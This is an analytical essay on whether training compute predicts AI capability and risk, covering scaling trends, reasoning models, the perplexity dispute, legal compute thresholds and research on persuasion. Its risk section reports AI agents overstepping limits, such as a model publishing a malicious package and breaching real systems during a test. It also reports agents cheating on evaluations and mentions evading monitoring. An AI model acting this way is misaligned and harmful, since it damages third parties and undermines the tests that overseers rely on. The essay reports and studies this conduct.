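Loss is an average over all kinds of text. Only a small share of the tokens on the web depend on, say, multiplying two numbers correctly, so a model could go from failing at multiplication to mastering it with hardly any change in its loss.

A smooth improvement can also look abrupt in use. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. Someone who only counts finished tasks will see an ability appear suddenly, although accuracy per step rose by only nine percentage points.

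Scores on MMLU, as reported by the newsletter Understanding AI, show how loosely a particular test follows compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase in compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.9 × 10^21 | | 32.4% |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 160× | 43.9% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 70× | 86.4% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The score rose by less than 12 points with the first increase in compute and by more than 42 with the second, which was smaller. OpenAI also improved its methods between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so compute doesn't explain all of the second gain. Anyone who had extended the line from GPT-2 through GPT-3 would have badly underestimated GPT-4's score. The test stopped being informative after that, because GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% and errors in about 6.5% of the questions make it almost impossible to score much above 93% honestly.

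Forecasts are more accurate when they start from several similar models and a broader set of tests. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight text-only Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of each other. Because the releases were so close, differences between the models probably come more from compute than from better methods. Extending the trend in their benchmark scores to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute predicts scores about equal to GPT-4.5's or slightly lower. This is decent evidence that scaling up pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, still improves scores. The comparison assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI's two estimates for GPT-4.5 differ more than threefold, and if the lower one is right, the model beat the trend comfortably.

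Compute predicts loss well and average test scores fairly well, but it predicts poorly when a particular ability will appear. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would be catastrophic, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the remark in his account of the reactions.

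### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Chinchilla performed better than Gopher with the same training compute, an example of algorithmic progress. Researchers usually measure such gains by how much compute they save. According to the 2022 formula, a model with Chinchilla's balance of size and data could match Gopher's loss with about 30% of Gopher's compute, a 3.4-fold saving. With constants refitted to the same experiments, the formula gives about half of Gopher's compute, only a 2-fold saving.

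Researchers can't retrain every old model with every new method, so they rely on statistics to study the whole field. Epoch AI combines the trend in its capability index with data on how much compute developers used for each model, then estimates how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. The two effects are hard to separate because a model from 2026 usually has both better methods and more compute than one from 2022. Secrecy about training makes this harder, because the models with the newest methods are also the ones whose compute is least certain.

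This helps explain why published estimates vary so much, from 2× to 6× a year in the International AI Safety Report. The value of an improvement can also depend on scale. The rules of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues diverge more as compute budgets grow, so switching from the first to the second saves a large lab much more compute than a small one, and no single yearly rate fits both.

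Estimates also depend on what counts as an algorithm. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to reasoning and other training after pretraining. An estimate based on test scores would count those gains as better software, while one based on loss would miss them. Sam McCandlish's figures for Anthropic, reported by 机器之心, point to large savings of some kind, since many of the Claude models released in 2026 took far less than 10^26 FLOP. But low compute and high scores don't show whether the savings came in pretraining or afterwards.

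### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries a problem many times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers.

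Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Training compute for the leading language models grew at about 5× a year throughout. If compute had produced the whole 6-point trend, a tenfold increase in compute would have raised the score by eight to nine points, but better algorithms must have contributed some of that gain. The growth in compute therefore can't account for a rise of 14 points a year. A chart of training compute shows a straight line through the period when progress on the index more than doubled in speed.

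The cause of the acceleration is less clear. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute at the time of use and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so the effects are hard to separate. It dates the acceleration in its own index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024 on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. These dates are approximate, but the earlier one suggests that something had started to change before the public saw a reasoning model.

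One of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In this test, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on this kind of task in reinforcement learning, which may be why progress on it did not speed up. If so, reinforcement learning has greatly improved the skills that developers train for and improved other skills less.

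Training-compute charts leave out the compute used to run a model after training. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that processing one token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. For Llama 3.1-405B that is 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take 8.1 × 10^15 FLOP. Training the model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as nearly 5 billion such answers. A company that served 100 million of them a day would use more compute on answers within seven weeks than it used on training.

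Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that recent progress probably doesn't depend mainly on spending ever more on each answer. If it did, it would slow once customers refused to pay. In a comment on the paper, a reader suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. Some of the speed-up could still be temporary, because reinforcement learning started from a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it very quickly at first. Once it makes up a large share, it can't keep growing much faster than the total.

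### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had trained each new GPT with roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. The publication Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, but Epoch AI estimated that it used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also judged that the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about as big as a typical year's improvement at the frontier. By these estimates, OpenAI made about a year's progress while reducing training compute, and a reader who judged the two models by their dots on a compute chart would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 as more capable.

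Epoch AI attributed the reversal to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had shown the limits of relying on a bigger base model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and had seen this as a disaster. Post-training offered larger gains for the money, but OpenAI didn't yet know how to make productive use of a huge amount of compute at that stage.

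For that reason Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary, and predicted that the model after GPT-5 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. That model, GPT-6 Astra, used nearly 10^27 FLOP, almost five times as much as GPT-4.5, and reached the level that the old pattern had implied for GPT-5. This is a good reason not to read GPT-5 as evidence that scale had stopped mattering. OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less training compute for a while, then went back to bigger training runs.

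### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, the logarithm of which is the loss, as a common measure of AI progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness that intelligence. OpenAI measured perplexity on held-out text from its own code.

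overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of the typical probability given to the right token, that is an improvement from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expected more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but that is a forecast about timing more than content. The link between 0.76 and mathematics was something OpenAI observed after training the model.

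The curve also bends sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. However, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had little held-out text, though Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the bend. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift a loss measured per token.

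OpenAI's chart has dates on the horizontal axis, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compute. Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on that axis. That plot would test the step from more compute to more capability, at least for prediction, far better than a compute curve or a loss curve alone.

Pachocki hoped that developers could also use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits, and would promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who had brought the compute curve to Congress eight years earlier, then called for agreed limits on how smart superintelligence gets, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

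Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws with McCandlish, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He objected to using loss as the basis for a limit, but he called it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to collaborate. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) presented the reply as a claim that the speed limit won't work, which makes Kaplan sound less favourable than he was.

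oaoage summarises his three reasons. Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can move the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. There is also a practical obstacle, since each lab measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two labs' curves fall but not how low they are.

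The first objection has strong evidence. On Anthropic's index of overall ability, OpenAI's o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite its worse loss, so a limit on loss set between the two would have allowed the more capable model and blocked the weaker one. Pachocki's view that reasoning only draws out what pretraining has put in is a partial answer. If reinforcement learning can improve a base model with a given loss only so far, then a limit on loss would eventually limit ability too. Recent models give this some support. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a markedly higher ability score than Claude Fable 5.2. But the published figures don't show where such a ceiling would be, or whether there is one, and a limit set without knowing that could still allow a great deal of progress.

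Anthropic proposed tracking overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers would find it harder to game several measures than one. They would also have to agree in advance on what to do when the measures give conflicting results, as loss and ability did for o3 and GPT-4.5.

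## Whether more training compute means more risk

A limit on loss or on compute makes sense only if more capable models are more dangerous. People who think so usually worry that a model could give expert help to someone who means harm, that an agent could do things nobody authorised, or that abilities could grow faster than developers can test and correct them. The evidence for each is much better in late 2026 than it was when Brockman or Hogarth gave their warnings, but it also shows that the danger depends heavily on things other than compute.

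### Expert help for people who mean harm

Some attacks are rare because few people have the skill to carry them out. If a model supplies the skill, more people can attack, and skilled attackers can work faster. Amodei made this kind of argument when he warned the Senate about biological weapons. The clearest recent evidence comes from hacking, where testers can check directly whether a break-in worked.

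Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the FrontierCyber tests, a model gets a security objective but no planted flaw to find. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a multi-stage attack, which requires planning, adapting and recovering from failures.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
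| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels are rough. The improvement is still large on every test that either model could do at all. How much of the improvement came from compute is unclear, because newer models are also trained with newer methods.

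People do misuse AI models. In November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic could intervene because the attackers were using its own service. Nobody can do that with a model that people download and run themselves, such as GLM 5.3. According to Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3 built its attacks against Firefox by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

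Still, a more capable model doesn't always mean more harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that risk also depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to attack, and how well society copes with attacks. The ability to find flaws in a browser is as useful to its maintainers as to attackers.

### Agents that do what nobody authorised

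An agent is a model that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. If something blocks the goal, the agent may take a step that nobody permitted. A weak agent will probably fail at that step, while a strong one may succeed and go on to the next.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

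Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. It needed an email address to register an account, and it first tried to get a phone number for the email signup, looking for cryptocurrency and trying credentials for payment processors. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

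This is good evidence that capability matters. A model that gave up at the email address would have harmed nobody, however reckless it was.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, its behaviour barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, by being willing to do harm to finish a task.

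In these incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. The models had been told to attack something and were running without the cyber safeguards included in the released versions. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

Other organisations have had similar trouble. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated with each other before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that agents from an outside evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff in October, but reached no private data. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a case that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own tests,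 in which researchers weren't sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

### Testing that falls behind

Developers rely on tests to find dangerous behaviour and on further training to correct it. If abilities grow faster than the tests improve, some of that behaviour will reach the public before anyone notices it.

Anthropic's assessment reports that the company's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A later scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, and a fourth turned up in August in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It looked for the cause in its training process but couldn't identify a single one.

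Misbehaviour can also make test results misleading. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only found a way around the task, and that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger models may be better at evading the monitoring developers use to catch misbehaviour.

Correction does work to some extent. Biased reasoning has become less common across Anthropic's released models over time, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further. The worry is that abilities may grow faster than the means to control them, and a compute chart has information only about the growth of abilities. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, tested seven leading models because it was unclear whether gains in safety were keeping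 up with gains in ability.

### Why scale doesn't settle how a model behaves

The best public comparison doesn't show the largest models misbehaving most, the pattern we would expect if size alone made models more dangerous. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

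Some of the figures in the table come from Gray Swan. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported the others, which are from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
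| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Flash is Google's name for its smaller and cheaper models, so greater scale is very unlikely to be the reason. The comparison also can't show that scale makes models behave better, because the developers trained these models differently and have mostly not published their compute. It does show that training and safeguards can make models from the same period behave very differently.

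The tracker also measures how well safeguards hold when people try to get help with weapons. Attackers broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons in 1.4% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7%. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. These rates don't measure how useful the answers were, which depends partly on the model's capability.

AISI's results agree with Gray Swan's. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat on some of the hacking tasks, but AISI found no clear trend as models became more capable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs each, three successive OpenAI models cheated 14.1% (GPT-5.4), 11.4% (GPT-5.5) and 12.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) of the time. AISI concluded that training techniques substantially shape this behaviour.

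The same model can behave very differently without any additional training compute. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see what their teammates had done. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it had been rejected.

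Anthropic's follow-up tests provided similar evidence. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. An unreleased model about as capable as Mythos 5 had behaved less badly in its own incident, stopping when it identified its target as real. In most reruns, however, it kept attacking, which suggests that its stopping was partly luck.

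Better behaviour doesn't necessarily mean less risk, though. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but Irregular found that it was much better at hacking. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays the same, since stronger models may do more damage when they succeed. A rough way to combine these effects is:

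expected harm = number of uses × share that go wrong × average damage when one does

The improvement from 80% to 30% divides the middle term by about 2.7. If the new models also do three times as much damage when they misbehave, or people use them three times as much, the benefit is gone. More compute can plausibly raise both the damage and the number of uses, because capable models can do more and attract more users. Its effect on the share of uses that go wrong depends on how developers train the models. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that better models make fewer mistakes, but people trust them with more. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

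### Dangerous models that take little compute

Some dangerous models need very little compute. Deepfakes are an early example, since the first GANs took about as much compute as AlexNet. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations, but lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The government evidently thought a specialised model could deserve attention at a thousandth of the compute.

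General-purpose models can also be risky at low compute. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) cites research showing that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data. Both risks appear in models far smaller than any the thresholds cover.

A small model can also become more capable without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one, which gives comparable ability for much less compute. Fine-tuning a model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the compute of its pretraining. Letting a model think for longer adds no training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a legal threshold as capable as models above it, though there are limits.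 Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much compute per answer might not be able to make good use of most of it.

These cases weaken the claim that low compute means low risk. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the most capable general models, which may bring dangers nobody has seen before, tend to require a lot of compute.

### Where the law draws the line

Legal thresholds are the most explicit use of compute as a stand-in for risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing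 systemic risk.

The US order required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected those models and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. California and New York have since used the same threshold in their own laws on frontier AI. The most extensive duties in California's law apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

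In mid-2025 Epoch AI knew of 33 models it believed were above the EU's threshold, and there must be more now. Far fewer are known to have passed 10^26. Public estimates put Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra above it, and probably GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected more than 200 models above 10^26 by the start of 2030, with a range from 61 in its conservative scenario to 528 in its aggressive one. The projection includes only notable models with a new training run, so a law that counted each fine-tuned version separately would cover more. Regulators will therefore have to deal with a rapidly growing number of models or raise the threshold.

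Conversely, a training compute threshold of 10^26 misses most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to Sam McCandlish's disclosure, even though some of them advanced the frontier.

### A cheap filter or a false measure

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds while conceding that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. In their account, compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and none of the correlations is perfect. A simple calculation shows how quickly this weakens the connection. Suppose each of the three correlations were 0.8, which is strong, and compute affected risk in no other way:

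0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

With a correlation of 0.51, compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats training compute as a less direct indicator of risk than capability, and concludes that regulators shouldn't use compute to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The case for using compute anyway is practical. Compute is easy to calculate, and cloud companies can help verify it without seeing how a model works. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented chips. Most importantly, a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators and companies to use compute only as an initial filter for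 choosing which models to examine, and then to base most of the safety measures on tests of the models themselves. They compare this to the EU's rules for online platforms, which use a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which platforms must assess their risks.

The 2026 incidents strengthen the argument about timing. All four of Anthropic's cases happened during its pre-release tests. A rule that applied only after a model had shown dangerous abilities would have come too late to require a secure place to test it.

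Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed compute threshold to work. No government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other figure, and researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B.

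That example is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters, while the thresholds count operations. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times as much as Llama 3 8B's 7.2 × 10^23. The smaller model still performed better with less compute, so the example supports a weaker form of Hooker's point.

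Her argument about change over time is harder to answer. If algorithms become 2 to 6 times more efficient each year, as the International AI Safety Report estimates, then an ability that took 10^26 FLOP of training compute in late 2023 would take between about 5 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP three years later. At most rates in that range, the compute needed would fall below even the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that this is a reason to lower thresholds, but they also give reasons to raise them, such as evidence that the models above a threshold are harmless, or too many small developers being covered by the rules.

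Hooker instead proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several performance measures. Using a percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But if models get bigger every year, the threshold would rise every year, even as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given dangerous ability. The index would be a better guide to risk than compute, but developers could calculate it only once they had a model to test.

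People also disagree about what counts as training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. That made sense in 2024, but it looks outdated now that developers put much more compute into reinforcement learning. The EU and California both count later training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts many of the criticisms of thresholds and tries to close the gaps, arguing that laws already rely on thresholds and that thresholds make it easy to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

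Much of this dispute is about what thresholds are for. Hooker is right that compute is a bad measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler agree. But Heim and Koessler are right that compute can still be a useful filter if it misses few dangerous models and the first check takes little effort. By that standard, the 10^26 threshold now looks too high. The EU's lower threshold catches more models but also brings more demanding duties, which seems to conflict with Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds.

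*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes caps on compute, enforced partly through security features in the chips. A cap relies on compute much more heavily than a filter does. If a filter wrongly flags a model, a closer look can correct the mistake, but a model that would exceed a cap never gets built, so no test can show whether it would have been safe. Aguirre can reply that allowing a dangerous model by mistake might be irreversible. That reply depends on his argument that people couldn't control superhuman AI, and the number chosen for the cap doesn't support that argument.

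### What a warning needs besides the curve

An author who argues from a compute curve to danger has to say who or what would cause the harm, and which ability it would take. This is now fairly easy for hacking, since there are test results, documented attacks and a model anyone can download. The 2026 incidents are relevant to a loss of control on the scale Aguirre fears, but they are much weaker evidence. They show agents going too far in pursuing an assigned task, while his argument depends on systems that people can't stop.

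The author also has to show that scale makes the problem worse. Training methods, safeguards and compute all change from year to year, so comparing this year's models with last year's can't isolate the effect of scale. The scaling-law researchers dealt with a similar difficulty by training many models the same way and varying their size. Researchers could use the same design to measure how often models of different sizes exceed their instructions, and how much damage they do when that happens. Developers could then repeat the experiment with different safety training to see whether the safeguards still work at larger scale.

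Finally, anyone who warns about risk needs a reason to think that safeguards won't keep up. Anthropic's failure to foresee the Mythos 5 incident is one, though the lower rates in its newer models justify some optimism. Compute growth matters here mainly because it limits the time available. If the next generation arrives in a year, developers have a year to find out why the last one misbehaved. Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause for the Mythos 5 incident.

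## What is known about whether such charts persuade

No one seems to have published an experiment measuring whether seeing a chart of training compute changes people's views on AI. Brockman's figure impressed some members of Congress at a 2018 hearing, who went on asking about jobs and competition, but one hearing can't establish whether such charts persuade. But researchers have tested other messages about AI risk and studied how people read graphs of exponential growth. Most of this evidence suggests that a compute chart alone would do little to make people think AI is dangerous.

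### Experts who read Situational Awareness

The closest thing to a direct test is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random: an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, or a WIRED article on AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

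Agreement shifted slightly towards concern after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. This is weak evidence that *Situational Awareness* doesn't persuade experts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. With groups that small, a comparison of two texts would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, roughly one point on the survey's five-point scale, and few five-minute readings have so large an effect.

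The written comments are more revealing. When Field asked what was implausible about the reading, one expert compared "OOM-level improvements in X-years" to the way the futurist Ray Kurzweil extends Moore's law until a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons, then declares that it will be as intelligent as a person. Another complained, "They extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints." Field doesn't match the comments to the texts, but OOM is Aschenbrenner's term, so the first expert had almost certainly read his excerpt. The comments show that an extrapolated curve can make an expert trust the rest of an argument less, but they can't show how common the objection is because they are selected answers to an optional question.

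### Whether an earlier date causes more concern

People who use compute charts as warnings often want to convince readers that powerful AI will arrive soon. They assume that readers who accept an early date will worry more. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested that assumption in an experiment with 2,440 US adults, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions, and each group was given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no date.

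Earlier dates generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs, and they didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date and found them more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group, but no different in their policy preferences. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible than a date two years away.

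This null result is much more informative than Field's because each group had around 600 people. Compute charts could still persuade people, though. The participants read a prediction but not the evidence for it, and a chart might make an early date more believable. The survey also took place in March 2024, when fewer people had seen what AI agents could do. And it concerned jobs, so it doesn't show how people would react to an early date for something worse.

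Two other studies also found little effect. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) reports three earlier experiments in which Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation without increasing their support for policies to prepare workers for it. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a prompt about AI's long-term effects did not significantly change whether local officials expected AI to be good or bad for the country by 2100. *Anticipating AI*, an experiment on beliefs about technological progress, may provide more evidence. Its registry entry gave an end date of September 2026 but withheld the design so that participants wouldn't learn of it.

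### Messages that describe the danger

Texts that describe the danger directly can change some opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found that it made little difference. To check that their method could detect a change, they gave another group of 97 Americans a set of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks (the "Doomsday packet").

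After reading the packet, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none, and the answers about testing were 37 times more probable. Bayes factors do not measure how far opinions moved. The result for fear of losing control over AI, the danger that most concerns Aguirre, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues questioned people right after they read the packet, so the changes may not have lasted.

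The packet mentioned the speed of progress. According to one excerpt, the "rapid and unpredictable progression of AI capabilities" might soon make them as powerful as nuclear weapons. But the packet also described what could go wrong, so the study can't separate their effects.

A talk followed by discussion may change people's views more than a reading does. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The host, Greg Kestin, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly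 bad, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The change depended on how much people already knew. The 15 who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, and none lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. That fits the idea that newcomers are the easiest to persuade, but the groups are tiny. The study also had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Kestin and Soares were studying the effect of their own event.

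A rougher poll gives a reason to doubt small shifts of this kind. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey in which members of the US public estimated the probability of disaster from AI before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest didn't change them. The average rose by about 1.3%.

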